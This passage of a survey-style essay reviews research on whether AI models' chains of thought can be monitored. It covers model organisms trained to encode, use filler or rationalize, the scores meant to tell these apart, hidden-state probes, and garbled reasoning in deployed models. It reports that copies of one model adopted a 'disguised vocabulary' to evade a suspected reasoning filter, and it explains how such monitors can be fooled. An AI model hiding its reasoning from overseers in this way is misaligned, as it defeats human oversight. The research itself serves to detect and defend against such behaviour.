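J is a matrix that estimates how a small change to the hidden state at one layer would alter the final layer's hidden states, averaged over many texts. Brauer and colleagues tried this lens on DeepSeek V3's two-fact questions. They found each of the three values most often at the same layer and position as with the logit lens, and the two lenses' success rates were within two points of each other.

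Both lenses read directions in the hidden states that correspond to tokens, so they can miss a computation that takes place in the attention patterns or in other directions. This limitation could be large, since the paper on the Jacobian lens reports that most of a model's internal features lie outside the part that this lens reads.

The intermediate results in these tasks were also easy to name in a word or two, such as a number or a city. A plan or an intention to deceive would be harder to identify, though related words might reveal it. In safety tests of Claude models that did not involve filler, the Jacobian lens detected words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" even when the model's output did not explicitly state such thoughts.

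Another option is to train a probe to detect one particular behaviour. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tried this to detect when a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. They tested small models that wrote out their reasoning, answered at once, or passed hidden states from step to step without writing. A probe on the hidden states at the answer was the most consistent detector across all three types. Turning the unwritten steps back into text worked about as well on mathematics but not on general questions. Such a probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour, so it can't detect behaviours nobody thought to look for.

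None of the models in the filler experiments was under training pressure to hide its computation. Brauer and colleagues do not establish whether their approach would work on a model that had learned to spread its computation across the hidden states or make it look like ordinary activity.

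## Three deliberately impaired models and three metrics to tell them apart

Decoding hidden states requires full access to a model and some idea of what to look for. Liu and colleagues proposed a less demanding check that uses only the probability a model gives to its own answer. They measure this probability before and after removing, replacing or rewording the chain of thought, much as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023, and turn each comparison into a score. The three scores are meant to show which fault a model has.

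To test the scores, the researchers needed models with known faults, so they trained one model for each fault. Such models are called model organisms, after the fruit flies and worms that biologists study to understand other animals.

### How the models were trained

All the models started as OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model with seven billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained and tested them on three kinds of puzzle:

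- Binary Alternation asks for the fewest swaps that would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, or −1 if that is impossible. The string 1100 needs one swap to become 1010.
- Calendar Arithmetic asks for a date, or for the number of business days between two dates.
- Largest Island shows a grid of 0s and 1s and asks for the size of the largest connected group of 1s.

They wanted tasks that a model could rarely solve without writing out its reasoning. Qwen3-4B, another small reasoning model, solved 15% to 18% of these puzzles when it answered immediately and 92.5% to 100% when it used a chain of thought.

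Each task had 5,000 training examples. The prompts differed between models, and so did some of the reasoning the models learned to imitate.

| Model | What the prompt added to the question | Reasoning in the training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | A request to think step by step | A correct solution |
| Rationalizing | The right answer, with a request for plausible reasoning | The same correct solution |
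| Encoding | A word list and an example of its use | The solution with numbers and key terms replaced |
| Filler ("internalized") | An instruction to reason about a different puzzle | A solution to that other puzzle |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check whether a model's reasoning is truly sound. They treated the healthy model as healthy because they assumed that the original OLMo had no serious fault and that training on verified solutions would not introduce one.

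The encoding model's text kept the logical structure of a solution, but its vocabulary was so odd that a reader would notice something was wrong. So the text is encoded reasoning, but it isn't steganographic in the strict sense.

### One formula for three scores

The model first writes a chain of thought and an answer. The researchers record p(original), the probability of that answer given the question and the chain of thought. They then change the chain of thought and record the probability of the same answer again.

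Necessity = (log p(original) − log p(removed)) ÷ −(log p(original) + log p(removed))

Substantivity = (log p(original) − log p(replaced)) ÷ −(log p(original) + log p(replaced))

Paraphrasability = (log p(reworded) − log p(original)) ÷ −(log p(reworded) + log p(original))

For Necessity, the model is told not to think and must answer without reasoning. For Substantivity, reasoning about an unrelated puzzle replaces the original. For Paraphrasability, GPT-4o-mini rewords the chain of thought, with instructions to keep its meaning and length.

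The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the minus sign makes the denominator of each fraction positive. The division keeps every score between −1 and 1, and higher scores are healthier. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 after reasoning and 0.15 without it, Necessity is 0.89. If the probability is 0.90 in both cases, Necessity is 0. The scores are based on the answer the model gave, whether or not it was correct.

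These are the signatures that Liu and colleagues expected:

| Model | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |
| Encoding | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Filler | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Rationalizing | Near 0 | No prediction | No prediction |

Unlike filler, which only has to be present, a code depends on the particular words. Liu and colleagues made no firm prediction for the rationalizing model's last two scores, because its answer does not depend on the text.

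### Small changes near certainty look large

The formula has a property that makes single scores hard to read. Write a for −log p(original) and b for −log p(reworded). Paraphrasability is then

(a − b) ÷ (a + b)

and depends only on how many times larger b is than a. When a model is almost certain of its answer, a is tiny, so a very small loss of confidence can multiply it several times over. At a probability of 0.99, a is about 0.010. At 0.95, b is about 0.051, or five times as much. Here are some invented cases:

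| Probability before paraphrase | Probability after | Fall (points) | Paraphrasability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 4 | −0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 89 | −0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.9 | −0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 40 | −0.54 |

A model that falls from 0.99 to 0.95 scores worse than one that falls from 0.50 to 0.10, even though the first will still give the same answer nearly every time and the second will now usually answer something else.

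This matters because reasoning models tend to be almost certain by the time they answer, often because the answer has just appeared in the chain of thought. It may explain why every model Liu and colleagues plotted on Largest Island had a Paraphrasability score of about −0.15 or lower throughout training, including the healthy model, which should have scored near 0.

Necessity has the same weakness in the other direction. If a rationalizing model is 99% sure of its answer with its reasoning and 95% sure without it, its Necessity is 0.67, which looks healthy even though the reasoning made almost no difference.

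Comparing an impaired model with a healthy one on the same task helps because both scores contain the distortion, but the distortion cancels out only if the two models are about equally confident. Reporting the raw change in probability or accuracy alongside each score would be a simple safeguard.

### Which score caught which fault

Liu and colleagues compared the models using Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups of scores are:

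d = (healthy mean − impaired mean) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within a group. In an invented example, healthy chains of thought have a mean Necessity of 0.30, rationalizing ones have a mean of 0.10, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.20. Then d is 1, which researchers usually consider large, but if the scores follow bell curves, a random healthy chain would score higher than a random rationalizing one only 76% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could run the scores on a model in use to detect problems, but a score that reliably separates two groups may still be a poor guide to a single chain of thought.

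The researchers measured the models before training and at four checkpoints, the last at step 62. Each metric detected the fault it was designed to detect. The gap in necessity between the rationalizing model and the healthy one grew during training, as did the gap in substantivity between the filler model and the healthy one.

Paraphrasability detected the encoding model, but its signal was clearest early in training and faded later, most visibly on Largest Island. A developer who measured only the finished model could underestimate the problem. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend computing all three scores repeatedly during training.

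The prediction that substantivity would be about the same for the encoding model as for the healthy one, with d near 0, held less well. At the last checkpoint, d was still positive on Calendar Arithmetic and slightly negative on Largest Island. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model needed longer training.

The encoding model's average Paraphrasability was negative with every paraphraser and setting tested, but only between −0.020 and −0.048, with standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.059. Those averages are closer to zero than the healthy model's scores on Largest Island. A fixed cutoff for "encoded" would not work across these settings, so the comparison with a healthy model is essential.

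### What happened to accuracy

A model that computes over filler should still get the answers right. Liu and colleagues found it hard to train the encoding and filler models without losing accuracy, and they think this may partly explain why some scores didn't behave as expected. These are the accuracies before training and at the last checkpoint:

| Model | Binary Alternation (%) | Calendar Arithmetic (%) | Largest Island (%) |
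|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 97 → 97 | 95 → 91 | 97 → 99 |
| Rationalizing | 100 → 99 | 97 → 98 | 98 → 100 |
| Encoding | 92 → 94 | 85 → 87 | 96 → 61 |
| Filler | 92 → 98 | 90 → 11 | 92 → 48 |

The filler model was probably guessing on Calendar Arithmetic, since its 11% accuracy is below what Qwen3-4B scored with no reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 93% at step 14 to 16% at step 30, so it seems to have stopped working on the real problem between those checkpoints. The original OLMo was also told to write about another puzzle, but most likely ignored this and solved the real problem.

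A model that guesses would still pass the Substantivity test for filler-token computation. If it gives its guess a probability of 0.15 regardless of the preceding text, replacing that text doesn't change the probability, so the score is 0, the value predicted in the table of signatures.

Necessity should distinguish computation over filler from guessing, because removing the filler should hurt only a model that uses it. But on Calendar Arithmetic, no model's Necessity rose much above 0.1 at any checkpoint, and some scores were negative, meaning the model was more confident without its reasoning. Even the healthy model barely seemed to need its text, although Qwen3-4B could do almost nothing on this task without writing. Either OLMo was much better than Qwen at answering immediately, or the score measures that need poorly. In both cases, Necessity could not have shown that the filler model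 was computing rather than guessing.

Binary Alternation is a better candidate for real filler-token computation. The filler model got 98% right, and the puzzle suits parallel computation because a model can compare each digit with an alternating pattern separately and then count the mismatches. But a model that still solved the puzzle in writing would also score 98%, and Liu and colleagues' printed example of irrelevant reasoning comes from Largest Island, where accuracy fell by almost half, not Binary Alternation.

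Liu and colleagues let the model write its own irrelevant text but did not report the filler uplift, which is how much better the model did with that text than with none. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* uses a rise in accuracy with a fixed filler as its evidence. Brauer and colleagues found large models that gain from filler with no special training, so those models might be better test subjects than one trained to imitate the behaviour.

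The encoding model's fall to 61% on Largest Island may also help explain why the Paraphrasability signal faded. If the model became less certain of its answers as it got worse at the task, the formula would have become less sensitive to rewording (a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 scores only −0.15). The signal could then have faded even if the model depended on its code as much as before. This is a guess, since a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

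### Faults that the prompt asks for

The prompts raise a more basic doubt about the validation. The rationalizing model's prompt contains the right answer, followed by "Please produce plausible reasoning for this answer". When the researchers remove the model's reasoning to measure Necessity, the answer stays in the prompt. Any model that can copy a number should give the same answer with and without reasoning, so low Necessity was close to guaranteed.

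Leaving the prompt unchanged was reasonable, because the test should change only the reasoning. In ordinary use, a hint that determined a model's answer would also still be there when someone deleted the chain of thought. But the result shows only that Necessity can detect rationalization when the prompt supplies the answer. It is weak evidence that the metric would detect rationalization in a model that settles on an answer because of its own bias or hunch. If the researchers had also removed the answer from the prompt, the model would have had to solve a hard puzzle unaided, and the same rationalization might have scored as healthy.

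A model given the answer in advance can draw on both that answer and its own working, and the training examples contained correct solutions. Liu and colleagues' argument that the reasoning cannot contribute to the answer is therefore a little too strong. Cox and colleagues found that an argument for the opposite answer often changed a model's answer on questions the model could answer without reasoning.

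The filler model has a similar problem. Its prompt asks it to reason about a puzzle other than the one it is answering. To measure its Substantivity, the researchers kept that prompt and replaced the reasoning with more of the same kind, so a score near 0 was again likely. For the rationalizing and encoding models, they replaced the reasoning and also switched to the filler model's prompt, so any change in the answer could come from either the new text or the new prompt.

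The encoding model had its word list in the prompt during both training and testing, so anyone who could see the prompt could read the code. A model that had developed a private code during reinforcement learning would have no such list in its prompt, and paraphrasing might affect it differently.

In all three cases, the model was at least partly following an instruction. The scores can detect these behaviours when a prompt requests them. It is an open question whether they can detect the same behaviours when a model hides them or gradually develops them during training.

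### Unfamiliar text and unfamiliar formats

Removing or replacing a chain of thought also puts a model in a situation it has rarely seen. A model trained at length on reasoning may do badly without it simply because the format is unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn that it may affect some model families more than others. To address it, they compare each impaired model with an unimpaired one of the same design, so that the unfamiliar format affects both.

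That handles differences between families well, but training made some formats more familiar than others. The filler model was trained on thousands of irrelevant solutions, while the healthy model was trained on none. The healthy model's confidence may therefore drop when its reasoning is replaced with irrelevant text, both because the text is unfamiliar and because useful content is lost. Part of the gap in Substantivity could reflect this difference in training.

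*Why2Speak* (2026) provides some direct evidence that this effect matters. It studied a model that reasons about whether to intervene in a conversation. Disrupting the format of the reasoning changed the model's decisions even apart from any loss of content, so counting changed decisions greatly overstated how much the model relied on what it had written. Comparing part of the real reasoning with neutral filler gave a fairer estimate, which was modest but statistically reliable. The same control would suit Necessity. If a model does as badly with neutral filler as with no text, the loss comes from the missing reasoning and not just from the absence of text.

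Liu and colleagues also note that a chain of thought that passes all three tests may still be unfaithful in other ways. They add that the scores do not apply to a model that reasons by passing hidden states from step to step, because it has no text to remove or reword.

### Tests against human judgement

The closest thing to an outside check concerns a related score. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains of thought that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful. One of its scores deletes each step in turn and averages how much the probability of the answer changes:

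score = (1/T) · Σ |p(answer, all steps) − p(answer, without step i)|

where T is the number of steps. A high score is meant to indicate faithful reasoning, since the answer depends on what the model wrote. On 633 chains of thought from two small models, the score pointed the wrong way. Its AUC was 0.349, so a random faithful chain scored higher than a random unfaithful one only about 35% of the time. Among correct answers, the figure was 33%.

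Angdembay and colleagues plausibly suggest that when a model has really solved a problem, it scores low because it can often work out the answer again with a step missing. A justification built around one particular answer may no longer lead to that answer once a step is removed, which raises its score. They conclude that the score measures how strongly the answer depends on the text, not whether the text is honest. They also cite a 2026 study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues in which related scores did worse than chance on models with deliberately built-in faults.

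Unlike this score, necessity is measured by removing the whole chain of thought and leaving any hint in the prompt. It can still go wrong for the same reason. A model that honestly writes out an easy sum would score low because it could have answered without writing. Liu and colleagues avoided this by choosing hard puzzles, but a stronger model would need harder ones.

The human labels are not ground truth either. A person reading a chain of thought cannot see what the model computed, and the annotators probably knew which answers were correct. In the release that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers, while counts from an earlier version give about 52%. Whether the answer was wrong predicted the label with an AUC of 0.696, better than any of the automatic scores. GPT-4o-mini, judging the text, reached 0.782 overall, with 0.830 on correct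 answers and 0.679 on wrong ones.

To avoid relying on the labels, Angdembay and colleagues also collected cases in which a model got a problem wrong, then switched to the right answer after a hint without mentioning the hint. The deletion score again ranked the chains in the wrong order more often than not, with AUCs of 0.389 and 0.251 for the two models. They acknowledge that this is partly due to how they set up the comparison, because the honest chains came from problems the model could already solve.

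Their other experiment is relevant to the rationalizing model. They gave seven open models the right answer and asked for convincing reasoning that led to it, in almost the same words as Liu and colleagues used. In every model, probes on the hidden states could distinguish these requested rationalizations from genuine solutions. But the researchers found no reliable signal when they applied probes from two of the models to the human-labelled chains. Against wrong answers in Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC was 0.431.

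Probes trained on the unmentioned hints did somewhat better. In Llama, they averaged 0.616 on wrong answers, which is modest but unlikely to be chance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes trained on mathematics problems did not carry over, and those trained on logic problems carried over only weakly. Requested rationalizations were the easiest to produce and detect, but they were the poorest match for human-labelled unfaithfulness. Angdembay and colleagues did not run Necessity itself, so their results don't show that it would fail on unrequested rationalization, but they are a good reason to test it on hint cases before relying on it.

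### Rival methods that look inside the model

Other researchers have tried to detect unfaithful reasoning using internal evidence. None of their methods is designed to separate the three faults, so they complement Liu and colleagues' scores more than they replace them.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), by Mirtaheri and Belkin, uses probes to detect when a model is arguing towards a hinted answer. According to Angdembay and colleagues, probes applied after the reasoning did better than monitors that read the text, and probes applied before the model had written anything did as well as those monitors. A developer could therefore flag some rationalizations before they start, at least for the kind of hint the probes were trained on. But an early prediction does not prove that the answer is fixed, which is also true of the probes of Cox and colleagues.

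*When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) combines a search for suspicious features in the text with a causal test of whether the answer depends on the reasoning. The two methods often disagreed, because reasoning with no suspicious features did not reliably drive the answer. In many settings the model mostly bypassed its written reasoning. The degree of bypassing varied by task and by layer, which is another reason not to generalize from three puzzles to other work.

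*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares the written reasoning with a trace of the computation behind it. For each sentence, the method selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It then traces which internal features contributed to those tokens, using a simplified stand-in for parts of the model. From these traces it builds a graph of how the sentences relate, and it builds a second graph from the model's hidden states, averaged over each sentence. It uses the distance between the two graphs as a measure of unfaithfulness.

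Shen and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on all four datasets in FaithCoT-Bench. Their method judges individual chains of thought, where group averages are least useful. However, the graph of the written reasoning also comes from hidden states, so it reflects how the model represents the sentences, which may differ from how a person would understand them. An overseer needs to detect that difference when a model reasons in a private code.

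## Garbled reasoning in deployed models

Liu and colleagues knew which fault each model had because they had trained it in. Nobody has that knowledge when a production model starts to reason in strange language unprompted. The best-known case is OpenAI's o3. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether training could stop models from covertly breaking rules, and read o3's reasoning for evidence of its motives. Some passages repeated ordinary words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" where they made no obvious sense.

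Schoen and colleagues showed that o3 sometimes departs from standard English, and they warned that reading a model's reasoning becomes less useful as such departures grow. They could not establish what function the odd words served. Anwar and colleagues reprint one of the passages and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. Outside researchers can't easily find out, because OpenAI doesn't show users o3's full chain of thought or let them edit it.

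### Four explanations for the same words

The odd words could be a private code in which "vantage" stands for some intermediate result. They could also be filler, in which case the model uses only the hidden states at those positions.

They could also be shorthand. "Disclaim" might be short for "I should tell the user that I couldn't confirm this". A reader who learned the model's usage could translate it, and a good paraphrase would keep the meaning. The line between shorthand and code is blurry, because until someone learns to read the shorthand, it is as useless to an overseer as a cipher.

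Finally, the words could be a useless by-product of training. Reinforcement learning often rewards a whole chain of thought when the final answer is right, so it can make words more likely even if they didn't help produce that answer. If so, removing them should not make the model's answers worse.

These are the results to expect if someone edits the garbled passages and has the model answer again:

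| Explanation | Reword in plain English | Delete | Replace with unrelated text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Filler | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls | Accuracy mostly holds |
| Shorthand | Accuracy holds if the translation is right | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| By-product | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |

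If deleting the garbled text doesn't change the model's performance, the text is a by-product. If deletion hurts performance but replacing the text with meaningless tokens doesn't, the text is filler. If replacement also hurts performance, the content matters, and rewording can show whether it is shorthand, which still works when paraphrased, or a code, which doesn't. Rewording is the hardest test to do well, because a careless paraphrase can lose the meaning of shorthand and make it look like a code.

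All three edits can also lower accuracy just by making the text unfamiliar, so a tester would need to try them on a stretch known not to matter. A real passage may also mix words that carry content with words that carry none.

In resampling, the tester has the model answer the same question many times, without editing its reasoning, and checks whether the garbled attempts are right more often than the readable ones. This shows whether garbled writing has an advantage over plain writing. It can't show whether the model used the garbled words, because a code or shorthand that worked exactly as well as plain sentences would produce the same accuracy.

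### What happened when only the readable part was left

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) used both deletion and resampling. Jose studied 14 reasoning models and had a language model grade how legible their reasoning was. Many of the models, though not the Claude models, wrote illegible reasoning and then a readable final answer. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions.

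When Jose forced a model to answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy dropped by 53%. This is decent evidence that some of the garbled text was useful, but it doesn't distinguish between the other three explanations.

To see why, suppose a model is adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and writes one unreadable line before its answer. If the line is in a code where "maple" stands for 7, deleting it removes the 7 from tungsten's 74. If the line is shorthand such as "W74 C6 sum", deleting it removes the 74 and the 6. If the line is filler, deleting it removes the positions where the hidden states held those numbers. In each case the model will get more of these questions wrong because it has lost something it was using.

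The size of the drop is weak evidence about what the removed passages do. Filler has usually added much less than this to the accuracy of large models, so the loss of extra positions alone probably doesn't explain the drop. But part of it may occur because cutting passages leaves gaps in the argument, which a model that has to answer immediately can't fill in.

In the resampling test, Jose found no correlation between legibility and accuracy across attempts at the same question. This makes it less likely that the models had found a private language better than English for reasoning. It also suggests that a model could reason readably without losing much accuracy, though training for readability might cause other problems.

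The two results are compatible. A model may depend on what it wrote in one attempt and still be able to solve the problem in plain words in another. Its reasoning might also become garbled mostly when an attempt is already going badly, which would hide a real benefit from the garbled text. Jose discusses hidden codes, training artefacts and leftover useless tokens as possible explanations, but these two tests can't distinguish between them. Replacing the deleted passages with neutral text would be a good next step, since accuracy should mostly recover if the passages were filler.

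### A card puzzle in partly readable shorthand

Claude models no longer look like an exception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, includes a long extract of nearly unreadable reasoning. Mythos 5 is the same model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5, with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had other models summarize several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training, and researchers reviewed the summaries and related transcripts. In a few training environments, the model's reasoning filled up with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis when it ran long. The model typically went back to a more normal style shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

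Reasoning was most garbled in a card puzzle environment. Near the end of training, in most episodes with long reasoning, the model started in understandable language that gradually became incomprehensible. Anthropic's extract, which it calls an extreme example, includes the fragment "J♦-THE-NEW-CANCER", a German swear word and a drawn-out "ARGH".

Some of it can be translated, though. The puzzle seems to be a patience game like FreeCell, in which a player can park a few cards in spare cells. The model writes "{6♠}+2", then "{6♠ 9♥}+1", then "{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL". This looks like a list of the parked cards followed by the number of free cells, since the two add up to three each time. Elsewhere the model lists four cards that would all need a cell at once and follows them with four skull emojis, presumably because the plan fails with only three cells.

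Consistent bookkeeping like this suggests that these lines are shorthand rather than a useless by-product. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the extract, where terms such as "rotator" are harder to interpret. It also doesn't prove that the model's moves depended on these lines. One could test this by changing "+1" to "FULL" partway through and seeing whether the next move changed. The gradual drift should also help a translator, because the model may have used the same abbreviations earlier in readable sentences.

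Technical errors exposed this model's chain of thought to the training process in a small fraction of episodes. Pressure on the reasoning text is one way that encodings can arise, so the errors are another reason not to rule out a private code. Anthropic doesn't link the errors to the garbled card puzzles.

Anthropic also found one case of something closer to a deliberate code. Several copies of Mythos 5 were solving mathematics problems in a workspace they shared by accident, and they kept killing each other's processes. Some wrongly suspected that a keyword filter was scanning their reasoning, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". An overseer could read that decision, but might see no such warning if a code emerged gradually in training.

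### Scoring legibility with another model

Developers need a routine way to measure how monitorable a chain of thought is, as well as striking examples of garbled reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind, have a language model score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility measures whether the user could follow the text, and coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer.

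Legibility and coverage are scored independently, which helps to distinguish encoded reasoning from filler. A complete solution in a cipher would score 0 for legibility but could score 4 for coverage if the grader decoded it and found every step. A row of dots would score 0 for coverage. However, a grader that can't decode the cipher will see no reasoning in it and may give it the same low coverage score as filler.

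Emmons and colleagues checked the grader by damaging good chains of thought. They put some into standard encodings, replaced words with nonsense in others, and rewrote some in the odd style that Schoen and colleagues had reported. Legibility fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, depending on how severe the damage was. The grader could therefore recognize writing like o3's. They then scored the correct answers of five reasoning models to hard questions, with these results:

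| Model | Legibility (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

No chain of thought scored below 2 out of 4 for legibility. The grader usually took points off for repetitive or convoluted writing and did not report any unusual encoding. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese, which the scoring rules penalize when the question is in another language, even though many people can read Chinese.

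These scores are hard to reconcile with Jose's results, but the two studies measured different things. Emmons and colleagues left out wrong answers so that a model's confusion wouldn't lower its score. If reasoning becomes less legible on harder questions, this would also remove some of the least legible text. Their scale is also lenient, since a long chain of thought with a few unintelligible phrases can still count as "mostly understandable" and score 3. They acknowledge that the method may overestimate how easy a model is to monitor outside benchmarks, and that it doesn't test models that are trying to evade a monitor.

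### Measurements on Claude models in 2026

Anthropic tracks illegible reasoning in its automated audits. One model probes the model under test in simulated situations, and a judge model scores the transcripts for "un-human-like thinking text that is difficult to follow", among other things. Across about 2,900 of these investigations, Mythos 5 scored clearly higher for illegibility than Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. In one transcript, Mythos 5 put a Chinese word meaning roughly "prove" in the middle of an English phrase.

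Anthropic reported a milder increase for Claude Sonnet 5. According to its system card, as quoted in *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*, its reasoning was generally not inscrutable but was occasionally so compressed that it was hard to follow. Illegibility has not risen with every release, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. Its audit, which used about 4,100 investigations per model, found slightly more illegible reasoning in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5.

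These comparisons are weak evidence of how often a person would be unable to follow the reasoning. Anthropic regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on the choice of scenarios. It also lists very long tasks among the audit's blind spots, which matters because the card-puzzle reasoning deteriorated as it got longer. Mythos 5 judged Mythos 5.1, and it might follow a related model's shorthand more easily than a person would.

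Anthropic also tested whether the important steps still appear in the reasoning. It gave several Claude models mathematics and physics questions that have a limited number of known solutions, and a judge checked whether the reasoning behind each correct answer mentioned one of them. Mythos 5 did about as well as the other Claude models, despite its denser writing. It is reassuring that a judge could evidently still find the method for those questions, but the result doesn't show whether a judge could do the same after a long stretch of garbled card-puzzle notes.

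Even readable reasoning can leave things out. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 could often carry out both its main task and a hidden harmful one without reasoning in writing, and expected it to be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. Anthropic agreed that it was probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but judged it about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which could be true even if Astra's writing is just as legible.

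The newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the models clearer than earlier versions, but this refers to communication in general. Mythos 5 could already write normal replies after garbled reasoning, so clearer replies would be poor evidence of clearer reasoning.

### Legible to whom?

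Anwar and colleagues point out that a judge can miss a code that looks entirely normal, or mistake strange text for a code when it is a harmless result of training. Their alternative is to compare how much the text helps different readers.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly gives a weaker model part of a stronger model's reasoning and measures how well the weaker model can continue from there. If a weaker model could pick up the card puzzle halfway through and finish it more often than it does with no notes, the shorthand would have a recoverable meaning. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the weaker model might be able to read the notes but still be bad at the puzzle.

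The paper combines this with measures of efficiency, including one that scores an n-token chain of thought as 1/n. Shorter text is often easier to read, but this measure would also reward the kind of compression that made Mythos 5 hard to follow. If the model compressed 8,000 tokens of plain English into 2,000 tokens of card symbols and arrows, its score on this measure would quadruple.

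## Which test and which defence fits which failure

To find out what a model gets from its text, a tester can ask it the same questions under four conditions: with its own chain of thought, with a paraphrase of it, with irrelevant text of the same length, and with no text. Showing that another model can read Mythos 5's card-puzzle notes, for example, doesn't show whether Mythos 5 relied on them.

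### Four accuracies for one set of questions

These invented figures describe a pure case of each kind. The questions are multiple choice with five options, so guessing scores 20%.

| System | Own text (%) | No text (%) | Paraphrased text (%) | Irrelevant text of equal length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 90 | 20 | 88 | 21 |
| Encoded | 90 | 20 | 28 | 21 |
| Filler | 90 | 20 | 89 | 88 |
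| Rationalizing | 90 | 89 | 90 | 89 |

The readable system's accuracy falls to chance without its text, and irrelevant text barely helps. Paraphrasing lowers its accuracy by only two points, so it must be using what the sentences mean. The encoded system has the same results except after paraphrasing, when its accuracy falls to 28%. It needed particular words, and the eight points above chance might come from code words that the paraphraser kept.

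The filler system also guesses when it has no text, but scores almost as well with irrelevant text as with its own. The rationalizing system scores about 90% whatever happens to its text.

The no-text condition should come first. In the other three columns, the filler and rationalizing systems are within a point of each other, so a tester who only paraphrased and replaced the text would learn that its content didn't matter, but not whether the tokens themselves helped. The no-text accuracy also shows how much the text adds. A 70-point gain is easily large enough for the tests to reveal a code, but a one-point gain leaves almost no room to detect one, so the tester needs harder questions.

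Replacing the reasoning with irrelevant text is a sensible second step. If this restores accuracy, the content of the reasoning contributed little to the answer, and a paraphrase test would reveal little. Paraphrasing can come last because it is the easiest step to get wrong.

The four conditions show how the reasoning text affects the answer, but not whether the text omits a cause of the answer. To find an omitted cause, the tester needs a fifth run that changes the prompt, by adding a hint or reversing the question, and lets the model write its own reasoning.

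### A system with more than one source of help

Real systems will rarely be this clean. Suppose that one scores 90% with its own text, 60% with none, 75% with a paraphrase and 70% with irrelevant text. Its text adds 30 points in total. If the effects add up, they split like this:

extra positions = 70 − 60 = 10

wording = 90 − 75 = 15

meaning that survives paraphrase = 75 − 70 = 5

The effects of extra positions and meaning may not be additive, because the model may be able to reach the right answer to a question in more than one way. Irrelevant text lets the model answer 10 more of every 100 questions correctly, but it might also have solved those 10 by reading its own plain sentences. Meaning alone would then add 15 points, but the calculation attributes only 5 to it because it counts the effect of the extra positions first.

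Effects can also depend on each other. If the model needs the extra positions to work out what its code words stand for, neither the positions nor the code would help much alone. Irrelevant text can distract the model. If the distraction makes five answers wrong while the extra positions correct 15, the net gain is 10.

A faulty paraphraser could produce the same four figures even if the text contained no code. Suppose the text is ordinary English that adds 20 points of accuracy beyond what the extra positions add, and the paraphraser drops a necessary number or condition in 15 questions out of 100. Accuracy would again be 90%, 60%, 75% and 70%. The tester would have to rule out paraphrasing errors before concluding that the text contains a code.

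The smallest share, the 5 points for meaning, could also easily be noise. With a separate sample of 200 questions for each condition, the standard error of the difference between 75% and 70% is about 4.5 points. Reducing it to one point would take about 4,000 questions per condition. Using the same questions in every condition usually reduces the error, and it also lets the tester see which individual answers changed.

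### Matching the defence to the failure

Most defences address one failure and leave the others alone.

| Defence | Encoded reasoning | Filler-token computation | Unfaithful rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the text as the model writes | Breaks codes in the wording, but not codes in the meaning | No effect | No effect on an idle argument |
| Remove filler | No effect | Removes the extra positions | No effect |
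| Compare answers to altered prompts | Does not reveal the steps | Does not reveal the steps | Exposes biases that someone thought to test |
| Decode the hidden states | Has worked on a simple cipher | Has recovered numbers and names | Can flag some hinted answers |
| Trust the text only on tasks that need it | Does not make the text readable | Works if the no-text test also allows filler | Rules out idle text, but not omitted causes |

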